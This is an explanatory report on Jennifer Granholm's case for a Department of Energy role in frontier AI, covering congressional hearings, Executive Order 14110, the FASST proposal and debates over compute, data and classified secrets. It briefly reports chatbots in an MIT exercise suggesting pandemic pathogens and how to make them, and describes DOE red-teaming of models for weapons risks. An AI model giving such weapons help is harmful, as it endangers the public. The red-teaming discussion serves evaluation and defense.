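# Jennifer Granholm's case for an Energy Department role in frontier AI

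## The Energy Department and AI before and during 2023

Jennifer Granholm, a former governor of Michigan, was US Secretary of Energy from 2021 to January 2025. In 2023 and 2024 she argued that her department should play a large role in the federal government's work on artificial intelligence. The Department of Energy (DOE) already had some of the world's fastest computers, a great deal of scientific data and tens of thousands of laboratory staff. Granholm wanted to use these resources to build AI for research and to test frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time) for dangers to national security.

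Energy supply is only part of DOE's work. The department grew out of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that followed it. Its Office of Science is the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains US nuclear weapons and works to prevent nuclear proliferation. Both rely on the 17 national laboratories, which DOE funds and oversees. Argonne in Illinois, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Lawrence Berkeley in California work mostly on open science. The weapons laboratories are Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California.

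Nuclear weapons are one reason DOE owns such large computers. The United States maintains its warheads without explosive nuclear tests, so NNSA scientists depend on experiments and simulation to judge whether an aging weapon would still work. Fusion, materials and climate researchers also need large computers. Granholm's deputy, David Turk (2023), testified that the department owned four of the world's ten fastest publicly benchmarked supercomputers. The world's fastest was Frontier at Oak Ridge, which in May 2022 became the first US exascale computer, one that performs at least a billion billion calculations a second. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2023) put the exascale program it had authorized at $1.8 billion.

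Training a large AI model takes much the same equipment as other supercomputing work. Andrew Wheeler of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which built the Frontier supercomputer, called it "a supercomputing problem" at a Senate hearing in September 2023, according to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*. DOE had no frontier model of its own, but its laboratories had some experience with foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. For example, a team from Argonne had applied language-model techniques to virus genomes to track how the COVID-19 virus evolved.

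### The laboratories' plans, 2019 to 2023

The laboratories were making the case for a big AI program before Granholm took office. From July to October 2019, Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley held four "town hall" meetings to collect ideas for the next decade of AI in science. More than 1,000 scientists and engineers attended, according to *AI for Science*, the Department of Energy's report on the meetings. A follow-up report by one of the department's advisory subcommittees (Department of Energy, 2020) puts attendance at over 1,300, from all 17 laboratories, 39 companies and more than 90 universities.

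In their April 2020 slides, *AI for Science*, Stevens, Taylor and colleagues presented AI as "What's Next After Exascale" and explained that they had modeled the town halls on the exascale meetings of 2007. Also in 2020, an Office of Science advisory committee recommended a major program in AI for science, according to an October 2023 Department of Energy presentation.

The people who first argued that DOE was the right home for AI were managers at laboratories whose big computing project was nearing its end, and they stood to run the next one. That is a reason to discount their claims about DOE's fitness somewhat, but not by much, because they also knew the machines and the data better than almost any outsider. DOE took up AI before ChatGPT made it fashionable in late 2022, so it was not simply following a trend.

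A second round of planning meetings added security to the agenda. According to Argonne National Laboratory (2023), the laboratories held three workshops in June, July and August 2022, guided by both the Office of Science and NNSA. Laboratories from both sides of the department worked together as organizers. Argonne lists Lawrence Berkeley and Lawrence Livermore for the July workshop, and itself and Sandia for August. The workshops led to the May 2023 report *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema and colleagues, 2023), whose program committee had one member from each of six laboratories, including three weapons laboratories.

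The workshops had six themes:

- working out which material or molecule would have a desired set of properties
- robots and AI that run experiments on their own
- fast AI substitutes for slow simulations
- AI for programming
- prediction and control of complex engineered systems
- foundation models that scientists could trust with scientific knowledge

All of these concern AI in DOE's own work. Testing companies' models was not a separate theme, and that half of Granholm's later argument seems to have become prominent only in 2023.

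### The Senate hearing of 7 September 2023

Four months after the laboratories' report came out, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee held a hearing on AI and DOE. Taylor (2023) reported in *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research* that the committee's chairman, Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, thought DOE's computers and experience with data gave it a "natural leadership" role. Manchin also wanted Congress to build on DOE's programs instead of duplicating them at other agencies.

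Turk, speaking for the department, argued that industry could not handle the risks of AI alone, for three reasons. Much of what the government knows about threats is classified, so companies can't see it. Companies invest according to what their customers want. They also now faced rivals backed by the resources of a state. He told the senators that DOE could help by "developing methods for assessing and red-teaming AI models". Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it do harm or fail.

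Turk's best example was nuclear weapons. DOE was already using its knowledge of weapons design to study how AI might shorten the time a country needs to build a bomb, and NNSA was working with companies to analyze their models' outputs and develop safeguards. DOE's claim is hardest to dispute here because an examiner judging whether a chatbot's answer about weapon design is dangerous has to know whether the answer is correct, and few people outside the weapons laboratories do.

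The claim is weaker for biology. Manchin had opened the hearing by describing an exercise at MIT in which students with no scientific training asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. When Manchin asked what DOE could do about this, Turk talked about working with the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, and acknowledged that other agencies already had many biodefense programs. Anna Puglisi, a Georgetown University researcher who testified beside Turk, added that getting from a genetic sequence to large-scale harm takes a great deal of biology. If Puglisi is right, a useful test has to measure how much a model helps with those later steps, which is much harder than checking whether it names a pathogen.

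The laboratories' case came from Rick Stevens, who ran computing research at Argonne and had helped organize the meetings since 2019. In his written statement, Stevens (2023), in *Testimony of Rick Stevens*, traced his views to seven town halls, evidently the four of 2019 and the three workshops of 2022. (He gave their total attendance as over 1,300, the number that the advisory subcommittee had already reported for the first four alone, so these counts are loose.)

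Stevens took up the obvious objection himself: why should the government build AI when it could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model? Researchers should use commercial systems as much as possible, he answered, but science and security needed more than those systems could offer:

- DOE held thousands of times more scientific data than the largest models had trained on, and companies would never train deeply on it.
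- Scientists running experiments or critical systems needed models with known training data and outputs they could check.
- Some work had to happen on classified or otherwise secure computers.

These are good reasons for DOE to be involved, but weaker reasons for it to build the models itself. DOE controls its data and could let a company train on it under contract. A company could also supply a model to run inside a secure computer. The need for known training data is probably the hardest to meet by buying a model, since developers often keep their training data secret.

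Stevens told the senators that the leading AI groups had about 1,000 researchers and developers working on a small number of models, and that DOE would need an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to get ahead of other countries. He said DOE was the only agency with all the necessary resources "under one roof", though it would need partners in industry and universities. He also conceded that the department had no overall strategy for aggressively using existing foundation models.

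Stevens's main point about testing was that people working by hand could not evaluate all the large language models in circulation, which numbered more than 100 in China and more than 1,000 in the United States. He proposed using supercomputers and other AI systems to do much of the checking. Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* reported that he also wanted basic research on alignment, the problem of making models act reliably in line with human values, which he said nobody yet knew how to solve. DOE would develop the techniques and offer them to regulators, but Stevens did not ask for regulatory power. The department was already talking to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that had written the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

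He described DOE as a "trusted neutral party" for this work. DOE does not sell chatbots, so it has no commercial stake in the results. But Stevens expected the laboratories to be a primary developer of AI models for science and national security, which would limit DOE's neutrality in evaluating other developers' models.

The sharpest doubts at the hearing were about secrecy. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the committee's senior Republican, said that more than 4,000 Chinese nationals were working at the laboratories as of 2021, and asked Turk whether the benefit of their work outweighed the risk of theft. Turk replied that DOE barred people who had joined foreign talent-recruitment programs and put extra protections on six sensitive technologies, including AI. He also argued that the country gained from foreign scientists, most of whom stayed. Kaushik (2023), who supported DOE's plans, warned in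 *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy’s Role*, a statement to the committee for the Federation of American Scientists, that a frontier model trained on classified data would give adversaries a single point of attack. Keeping such data in separate systems limits what a thief can get from any one of them, and training one model on all of it would remove some of that protection.

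Turk also told the committee about a proposal called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), based partly on the laboratories' report. Kaushik's statement refers to FASST and a new DOE office for emerging technologies as proposals already under consideration. A week later, Granholm (2023) testified before a House committee and, in *Testimony of Secretary Jennifer M. Granholm*, listed DOE's assets in almost the same words as Turk.

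### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, less than eight weeks after the Senate hearing. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has the full text. It set tasks for many agencies, and these were the main ones for the Secretary of Energy:

| Task | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
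| Start a pilot program to strengthen existing training for scientists, with the goal of 500 new researchers by 2025 | 120 days | 27 February 2024 |
| Publish a report on how AI could improve the electric grid | 180 days | 27 April 2024 |
| Develop tools that make it easier to build foundation models for basic and applied science | 180 days | 27 April 2024 |
| Expand partnerships that use DOE's computers and testbeds to build foundation models for science, energy and national security | 180 days | 27 April 2024 |
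| Establish an office to coordinate AI and other emerging technologies across DOE's programs and the 17 laboratories | 180 days | 27 April 2024 |
| Develop a plan for AI evaluation tools and testbeds, and carry it out as far as the law and available money allow | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |

DOE launched the coordinating office early, on 12 December 2023, as Dabbs (2023), in *DOE launches AI office*, reported.

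The evaluation task came closest to what Turk had offered in September. At a minimum, DOE had to develop tools to test whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. The tools had to work on existing systems and on those that developers would plausibly build next. DOE also had to develop guardrails to reduce the risks, and it could do this work only to guard against these threats.

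But Biden did not put DOE in charge of AI safety. Commerce, acting through NIST, was to write guidelines for red teaming in coordination with DOE. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their training plans and test results to Commerce. Homeland Security was to lead a study, with DOE's advice, of how AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The order's paragraph on DOE's evaluation tools did not require any company to give DOE a model to test.

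The reporting rule also allows a rough check of the claim that DOE had the computers to build frontier AI. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than developers were known to have used at the time. An exascale computer, which does 10^18 operations a second, would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to do that many. AI training would take less time because it uses less precise arithmetic, which such machines run several times faster. But to train a single model of that size, DOE would probably still have had to take a machine like Frontier away from the other scientists who depended on it for many months. The Federal Register text contains no new money for more computers.

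President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). All the deadlines in the table had passed by then.

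## What Granholm said in Congress and in speeches

Granholm made DOE's case more briefly than Turk or Stevens. Her main statements on AI came at two congressional hearings, a meeting with technology companies and a conference speech, all between September 2023 and October 2024.

### The House Science Committee, September 2023

On 14 September 2023 Granholm was the only witness at a hearing on DOE's research, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *An Update on the Department of Energy's Science and Technology Priorities* (2023). AI takes up about two paragraphs of her eight-page written statement. In them Granholm argued that the federal government had to use AI for good and reduce its "considerable risks", and that DOE could help with what it already had:

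- computing capacity
- well-curated data from experiments and simulations
- algorithms and methods
- relationships with industry
- a skilled scientific workforce

Granholm did not name the risks or offer to test companies' models. She promised "trustworthy AI solutions" for work where mistakes have serious consequences, such as running the power grid or maintaining nuclear weapons, but that promise concerned the reliability of DOE's own systems.

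The statement also calls the Office of Science "uniquely positioned", referring to its role in new technology in general, from AI and fusion to particle accelerators, not just AI. Granholm added a condition, "with adequate funding provided". In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the national laboratories by $2.75 billion for fiscal 2026, and her successor, Chris Wright, told senators he was "keen" to restore some of the money, FedScoop reported.

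Granholm went a little further when she answered questions, saying that DOE had used AI in some form since the 1960s and that this gave it "unique insight" into what AI could and could not do, according to Nextgov's *Energy focused on emerging technology R&D to combat climate change*. DOE was founded in 1977, so she must have been counting its predecessors. She may have been thinking of Argonne, where researchers began writing programs to prove mathematical theorems in the early 1960s. Those programs followed logical rules that people had written, and experience with them is little help in predicting how a large model trained on internet text will behave.

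She also described a program with the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, to keep AI research in universities and national laboratories. Nextgov paraphrased the alternative as having foundation models concentrated in the private sector.

### The Seattle roundtable, February 2024

Five months later, Granholm was asking the private sector to build such models with her. On 23 February 2024, she and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, met technology executives at the Seattle offices of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). GeekWire listed Microsoft, Amazon, the chipmakers Intel and Micron, and two AI companies, Scale AI and SambaNova. Leaders from PNNL, Lawrence Livermore and Argonne also took part. GeekWire did not list OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which then had the strongest models, though Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor.

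The organizers kept reporters out of the discussion but released the opening remarks. Granholm set three topics: building foundation models together, reaching the executive order's target of 500 new AI researchers, and the benefits and costs of AI for the energy system. DOE mainly offered data, and Granholm said the department had "the largest amount of classified and unclassified scientific data in the world", which made it "a great time to discuss a partnership".

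GeekWire quotes no figure for this claim, and outsiders can't check the classified part because other governments don't publish how much secret data they hold. The claim is plausible, since DOE runs 28 large research facilities open to outside scientists, including X-ray sources, neutron sources and supercomputers. Granholm used it to argue for working with companies, not for DOE building models alone.

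Senator Cantwell, more than Granholm, described the laboratories as places to test AI. In *Sec. Granholm AI Press Conference Remarks*, Cantwell (2024) called them "test beds" for hard problems that individual companies could not solve, such as AI's electricity use.

### The Senate Appropriations subcommittee, May 2024

On 22 May 2024 Granholm presented DOE's budget request, which included $455 million for AI, to a Senate Appropriations subcommittee. According to the transcript posted by Forbes (2024), she told the senators that AI and quantum computing were key to the economy and defense, and that DOE was "uniquely positioned to drive them forward". This time she applied the phrase to AI and to the whole department. She added later that the United States had the world's top two exascale computers, which was true among machines whose owners submit results to the public ranking.

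Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, home of Los Alamos and Sandia, asked how the laboratories would take part in a major AI project that DOE had recently announced. He evidently meant FASST, DOE's proposal to build AI systems for science, energy and security. Granholm spoke for about a minute. She said the laboratories had the exascale computers and were "where the tools for leading in AI exist", that DOE was meeting the executive order's deadlines, and that training 500 researchers would be critical. She did not explain how the laboratories would take part in the project.

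She then said she was worried about having enough electricity for AI, hoped AI could teach people to use less, and thought NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, had just halved its chips' energy use. Finally, she mentioned "the negative uses of AI" and handed over to Jill Hruby, who ran NNSA. Hruby told the senators that NNSA was red teaming AI models for weaknesses that adversaries might use and was "really well along" in this work.

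### The NVIDIA summit and the battery example

Granholm gave her fullest speech on AI in October 2024, at an NVIDIA conference in Washington. It lasted 15 minutes, according to NVIDIA's *US Energy Secretary Highlights AI's Role in Science, Energy and Security* (2024). She said the country needed AI "for both offense and defense". Offense meant solving big problems such as climate change and cancer. GovCIO Media's *Energy Exploring AI in Clean Energy, Supercomputing* quotes her at greater length on defense, which meant keeping "the bad guys" from using AI for harm, or at least detecting and averting it. She also said that companies and outside researchers could use DOE's supercomputers and its testbeds for new AI chips.

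Her main example was a search for battery materials by PNNL and Microsoft. GovCIO Media quoted her as saying that they narrowed 32 million potential materials to 23 "within a matter of weeks", and that the same work would otherwise have taken years.

An example with invented running times shows why AI helps so much. Suppose an accurate physical simulation of one material takes an hour on one processor. Simulating 32 million materials would then take about 3,700 years on one processor, or more than four months on 10,000. A model trained on earlier simulations can estimate the same properties much faster. If each estimate takes a tenth of a second, one processor can cover the whole list in 37 days. Researchers can then run the slow simulations only on the few candidates that still look promising.

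The speed-up is believable, but it applies only to the first step. Someone still has to make the materials, test them in a battery and find out whether a factory can produce them at a reasonable price. GeekWire reported that the search did lead to a new material that could greatly reduce the lithium in batteries.

The example is also weaker support for DOE's computers than it sounds, because the screening ran on Microsoft's cloud. PNNL's scientists made and tested the chosen material. The AI consisted of specialized models that predict materials' properties and are much smaller than frontier models. The project mostly supports a division of labor in which a company provides the computing and a laboratory provides the chemistry.

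### Electricity, and how often she talked about AI

Granholm spoke publicly about AI's demand for power more often than about DOE's own AI work. Dabbs (2024), in *Granholm on AI, climate law and solar 'big-footing'*, reports that she told an Axios event in March 2024 that rising power demand from AI and cryptocurrencies "was literally keeping me up last night". She added that AI might speed up permits for new power projects, and that the administration was developing a pilot on public lands.

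In an interview that spring for Axios' *Granholm eyes talks with Big Tech on AI power needs*, she called AI's demand for power a "problem" but said AI itself was not, because it could help solve it. DOE was looking at whether technology companies could host small nuclear reactors beside their data centers. She wanted to speed up talks with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. In October she told the NVIDIA audience that data centers would raise demand on the US grid by about 15%.

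In several major speeches, Granholm barely mentioned AI or left it out. RTO Insider's *Overheard at CERAWeek 2024* (2024) described that year's CERAWeek, a large energy conference, as "all about data centers and artificial intelligence", but her address there, *Remarks as Delivered by Secretary Jennifer Granholm at CERAWeek 2024*, mentions neither. In May, two days after the Senate hearing, she spoke to ARPA-E, the DOE agency that funds risky energy research. That speech, *Remarks as Delivered by Secretary Jennifer M. Granholm* (2024), mentions AI once, in a suggestion to build data centers that need less power for cooling.

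Granholm gave her farewell speech to the national laboratories on 16 December 2024, with about 2,000 people watching online. In Granholm (2025), *Secretary of Energy Jennifer M. Granholm Farewell Remarks*, she praised the laboratories' work on fusion, vaccines and a Mars rover, and named the exascale computers among their tools, but did not mention AI.

| Date | Occasion | AI as a tool or a threat | AI's electricity use |
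|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2023 | House Science Committee | DOE's assets for AI | Nothing |
| 23 February 2024 | Seattle roundtable | Foundation models, training researchers | One of her three topics |
| 6 March 2024 | Axios event | Faster permits | Demand keeping her awake |
| 18 March 2024 | CERAWeek | Nothing | Nothing |
| Spring 2024 | Axios interview | Could help with the power problem | Reactors at data centers |
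| 22 May 2024 | Senate Appropriations subcommittee | The laboratories' computers and tools | Having enough power |
| 24 May 2024 | ARPA-E summit | Nothing | Cooling for data centers |
| October 2024 | NVIDIA summit | "Offense and defense", batteries | 15% more demand |
| 16 December 2024 | Farewell to the laboratories | Nothing | Nothing |

Electricity came up on six of these nine occasions, and DOE's resources for building or testing AI came up on four. The table leaves out some hearings, but press reports on two of them also focus on energy. *4 takeaways from Granholm's Capitol Hill appearance* (E&E News) describes House members' concerns about nuclear and hydropower budgets in March, and *4 takeaways from Granholm's fiery House hearing* (Portuondo, 2024) describes fights over the grid, electric vehicles and gas exports in May.

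This is roughly what one would expect from an energy secretary, whom Congress and the press hold responsible for the power supply. But it means AI for science and security was a secondary theme in her public work, one she raised mainly when the audience or the question called for it.

### Do DOE's assets justify building frontier AI?

Granholm never set out her argument in full. Pieced together, it rests on DOE's computers, data, people, security experience and public purpose.

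The part of Granholm's case that rests on the department's computers has weakened most. When she first testified, its Frontier supercomputer had about 38,000 graphics processors, the type of chip developers use to train AI. That put it in the same range as the largest clusters companies were then known to use. Companies have since built far larger ones.

It is hard to tell from published speeds how much larger AI data centers are, because scientific and AI computing use different arithmetic. Exascale ratings count operations on 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Simulations of warheads or the climate often need that accuracy because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI training usually uses faster, less precise arithmetic, with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Comparing an AI data center's speed with Frontier's exascale rating therefore exaggerates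 the gap. Some recent AI chips are also slow at 64-bit arithmetic, so a data center full of them would be a poor replacement for DOE's machines.

Electric power is a cruder but fairer measure. According to the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore drew about 30 megawatts during its benchmark run, Aurora at Argonne about 39 and Frontier about 25. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that Colossus 2, the largest one operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. That is about ten times as much as DOE's three exascale machines together. The gap in AI training capacity is probably wider, because newer chips do more of the arithmetic used in training per watt. DOE can still train sizable models for science, but its computers are no longer a reason to expect it to match the leading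 companies.

DOE's data are a better argument, though mainly for scientific models. Much of it is detector readings, images and simulation results, while general models learn largely from text and code. Records of particle collisions could help a model predict how particles behave, and a company can't easily get them elsewhere, but no amount of them will help a model learn to write software.

DOE's laboratories employ thousands of scientists who can tell whether a model's chemistry is right, and engineers who know how to run very large computers. Far fewer have trained a frontier model, since most people with that experience work at a few companies. Granholm mentioned the target of 500 new researchers in both Seattle and the Senate, which suggests that she thought the government was short of AI specialists too.

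The laboratories' security experience, an argument Granholm left largely to Turk and Hruby, is a better reason for the department to test AI models than to build them. Experts in weapons design can test a company's model if they have access to it, without the department building a rival. Testers who have never trained a large model may overlook things, but the laboratories could learn a good deal by training smaller ones.

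Granholm's remaining argument is about public purpose. She told the NVIDIA audience that AI should be "shaped to serve the public interest", which fits Turk's point that companies invest according to what their customers want. This justifies public money for problems without paying customers, but it favors DOE only where the problem is already DOE's job, such as maintaining old warheads. The argument also fits poorly with her choice of partners. If the worry is that a few companies control the best models, working with Microsoft and Amazon helps only if DOE gets terms that let other researchers use the results.

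None of this is an argument for DOE building a general frontier model, because, as with Stevens's case, DOE could use most of these assets with a company's model instead. Granholm usually asked for narrower foundation models for science, energy and national security, and she wanted partners.

At the same NVIDIA summit, Helena Fu, who directed DOE's new Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, made what is probably the better argument, one that holds even if DOE never catches up in computing. Models that can reason about science "will only bring you to the door of DOE and the national labs", GovCIO Media quoted her as saying. To get further, AI and scientific systems would need access to each other. However good a company's model becomes at proposing new alloys, someone still has to make the alloy and put it in an X-ray beam.

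## The new office and the FASST proposal to build AI for science

Fu had held her job for less than a year when she made that argument. Her Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (CET), the coordinating office that the executive order required, had opened in December 2023.

### The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies

CET covered AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors. Taylor (2023) reported in *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office* that it would coordinate research, develop partnerships with universities and companies, and inform policy. According to MeriTalk, it was also DOE's single point of contact for them. Fu said in The Hill's *Managing emerging technology at the Energy Department* that the office would focus on "setting a vision" and do no research itself.

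Fu was also DOE's chief AI officer, a post that the executive order required. The office's duties included AI governance, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies*, so Fu had to both promote AI and make sure that DOE used it safely.

At the launch, Granholm promised that CET would use DOE's scientists and technical capabilities "in the interest of American security and competitiveness" (Daily Energy Insider, *DOE launches new Office of Critical and Emerging Technology*). She did not mention AI by name. In May 2024 she asked Congress for $5 million for the office, about 0.01% of DOE's $51 billion request. That might pay for a small staff. The research money stayed with the Office of Science, NNSA and other programs, so Fu could get little done without their agreement.

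### What FASST would have built

Turk announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI exhibition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", Axios reported in *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. Fu told Axios that FASST would take on problems that companies would not or could not invest in.

The Department of Energy followed with a roadmap on 16 July. In *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the department said it aimed to build "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" with universities and companies. Granholm said in the announcement that FASST built on DOE's role as the nation's "steward of advanced supercomputing" and would provide "a national capability in AI".

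The plan had four pillars: data, computing, models and applications. The most detailed targets come from *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, a set of slides that Stevens (2024) presented that May. These targets were a laboratory leader's plans, and Congress had not agreed to fund them.

The data pillar would have turned DOE's scientific records into training data for AI models. Different instruments store their results in different formats, often without the labels needed for training. Stevens wanted 1,000 trillion tokens (the small pieces into which developers divide data for training) within five years. He estimated that GPT-4 and Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, were each trained on about 15 trillion. But a model may learn much less from a trillion tokens of similar detector readings than from a trillion tokens of varied text, so the comparison may overstate the value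 of DOE's data.

Stevens wanted computers dedicated to AI, so that training would not displace other users of DOE's supercomputers. He aimed for 200 "AI exaflops" (200 billion billion low-precision operations a second) within a few years, about ten times what he thought the existing exascale machines could do. The target for fiscal 2030 was 1,000 AI exaflops.

Stevens wanted to train about ten frontier models a year. By a rough calculation, the early target of 200 exaflops would have been too low if each model had a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and trained on 100 trillion tokens, though it could have handled smaller models. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so one model of that size would need 6 × 10^26 operations, or about 35 days on a 200-exaflop system at full speed. Ten would take 347 days, and real training runs well below a machine's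 rated speed.

The third pillar covered the models and research into whether people could trust them. Stevens listed 11 possible models for subjects such as materials, biology, the power grid and nuclear security. The last pillar would adapt them to particular jobs, with a target of 60 applications and 20,000 users by 2030. Stevens thought the whole program would need the equivalent of 2,000 full-time staff.

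Later in 2024, CET asked the public how DOE should work with outside institutions to carry out the roadmap. *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt* (Lockwood, 2024) quotes the request, which also sought comments on the program's workforce and governance. By then, DOE had a clear idea of what it wanted to build but was still working out who would build it and who would be in charge.

### How a science model differs from a chatbot

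The model behind a chatbot learns mainly by predicting the next token in text, so it learns chemistry mostly from what people have written about it. A chemistry model can learn from calculations or measurements instead. For example, its developers might give it the positions of the atoms in a material and have it predict the material's energy. Software compares the prediction with the result of a slow, accurate simulation and adjusts the model to reduce the error. After many examples, the model can stand in for the simulation, as in the battery search, but it can't write about materials.

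One such model in Stevens's slides is MACE-MP-0. Its developers trained it on the Materials Project, a database of calculated material properties, and its uses range from battery cathodes to water and combustion.

Fu drew the contrast more sharply in Senate testimony in September 2024. She said that ChatGPT had learned from human writing across the internet, while FASST would use scientific data of known origin and was "not training on the internet". Stevens's diagram of the training data, however, includes general text, news and computer code alongside experimental results, so the real difference was in the mixture. Including general text makes sense because a model needs language to follow a scientist's instructions or read the literature.

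Fu also suggested that models trained on scientific data could follow the laws of physics. They can, but the data alone do not guarantee it. Unless developers build a law such as conservation of energy into the model, its predictions may violate that law in cases unlike its training examples.

### The money and the Senate bill

In her May 2024 testimony, Granholm requested $1.9 billion for critical and emerging technologies, including the $455 million for AI. The AI money also had to cover work outside FASST's new models, such as using AI to maintain warheads and detect foreign nuclear programs. She did not name FASST in her written statement.

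Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, proposed a much larger sum on 10 July 2024, six days before the roadmap came out. They introduced S. 4664, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), which would have set up FASST by law and authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. Kaushik had told Axios in May that the program would arguably need tens of billions over five years, and a former congressional staffer said the laboratories had discussed that level of support in 2023.

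| Proposal | Yearly amount for AI | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Granholm's fiscal 2025 request | $455 million | About $2.3 billion, if repeated |
| S. 4664 as introduced | $2.4 billion | $12 billion |
| Kaushik's estimate | No yearly figure | Tens of billions |
| S. 4664 as the committee approved it | No amount set | No amount set |

The $2.4 billion matches the yearly total in a laboratory plan for the four pillars. *FASST & Related AI Initiatives*, a set of slides by Hoisie (2025), lists $700 million, $1 billion, $500 million and $200 million a year. The slides are later than the bill, so we can't tell from them whether the senators took the figure from the laboratories or the reverse.

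The bill defined frontier AI as "the leading edge of AI research that remains unexplored", including models more capable than the best existing ones and any model with more than a trillion parameters. That threshold was a poor guide to ability even then. In his May slides, Stevens said GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters but judged a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to be close to GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer model.

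The bill defined a foundation model as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters and was good, or could easily be made good, at tasks that seriously threatened national security, the economy or public health. It also directed DOE to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science, but a harmless climate model would not qualify under a literal reading of the definition. The drafters seem to have reused a definition from the executive order that was meant for dangerous models.

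*The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025) records the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' discussion of the bill on 12 September 2024. Manchin repeated his 2023 case for building on DOE's laboratories, and added that markets would not meet needs such as nuclear security. He also showed a chart that put China's share of high-quality AI research papers at 37% and the United States' at 13%, as a measure of how far the country had fallen behind. Kaushik, one of the three witnesses, later said that American companies' frontier models were "undisputedly in the lead". Both can be true because paper counts don't measure much of what companies build.

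Manchin worried that the National Science Foundation might duplicate DOE's work. Fu answered that the foundation trained people and funded university researchers, while DOE ran large facilities and tackled problems that needed big teams. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge, the third witness, agreed and added that Oak Ridge, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD had developed software that could train a trillion-parameter model on Frontier.

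None of the witnesses opposed the bill, and no senator asked why DOE should train its own models instead of adapting a company's. Manchin submitted a letter of support from AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron. All five make or design computer hardware, so they stood to gain if DOE bought more of it.

The committee sent an amended bill to the full Senate on 21 November. It still included FASST, at least eight AI research centers, a permanent legal basis for CET and the 500 new researchers. But it no longer included the $2.4 billion a year or a guarantee of at least $30 million a year for each center. Even the original bill would only have authorized the spending, because Congress provides the money separately through appropriations.

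The bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Congress then passed a stopgap law for fiscal 2025 that kept most agencies near their previous funding. FASST "never got beyond the planning stage", according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a 2026 analysis by IFP, a Washington think tank.

### A single store of secrets

Kaushik thought FASST was arguably the Biden administration's most important AI initiative, but repeated to Axios his 2023 warning that a model trained on classified data could become a single point of attack. He wanted strong cybersecurity built in from the start.

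Besides the risk of theft, a model trained on every program's secrets might reveal them to cleared users from other programs, who normally see only what their own work requires. Training a separate model for each program would limit the damage, but each model would learn from less data. Another option is to keep the secret documents out of training and let the model look up only those that the user is allowed to read.

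Axios does not report a reply from DOE. The FASST plans partly addressed the concern, because Stevens's diagram separates open-science models from national-security models. This would help keep secrets out of public models but would not keep one weapons program's secrets separate from another's. S. 4664 required a plan for handling classified data securely and left the design to DOE.

The argument at the September hearing was mostly about Chinese espionage. Kaushik praised DOE as ahead of other agencies on research security, but wanted clearer boundaries between open and secret work and better protection for research partnerships with companies, on which FASST depended. Fu cited much the same safeguards as Turk had in 2023, along with the screening of foreign visitors. Barrasso thought DOE had not taken the threat seriously. He said that a contractor had written an unclassified report on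 counterintelligence at the laboratories in April 2023, and that Granholm had then classified it. If so, outsiders had little chance of judging how well DOE would protect a model containing secrets.

### Which ideas were Granholm's?

Granholm's wording mostly follows earlier documents. In May 2024 she requested money for foundation models "to support new applications in science, energy, and national security". Stevens's summary of the executive order has the same phrase, with "that support" instead of "to support".

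Granholm may have been the first to claim that DOE had the most classified and unclassified scientific data in the world, which she did in Seattle in February 2024. Stevens made almost the same claim in slides three months later, Fu repeated it in September, and the bill called DOE's data "unrivaled". But officials in one department share talking points, and Stevens had boasted about the quantity of DOE's data in 2023, so the similarity is weak evidence that the others got the claim from her.

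The bill gives more direct evidence of the laboratories' influence. It named two laboratory reports and required DOE's strategic plan to be consistent with them. The bill's four program components match the FASST pillars, and it also cited the executive order. At the hearing, nobody credited Granholm with FASST. Fu mentioned "the Secretary" only when discussing electricity for data centers, on which Granholm had asked her advisory board for recommendations.

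| Idea | Earlier source | Granholm's part |
|---|---|---|
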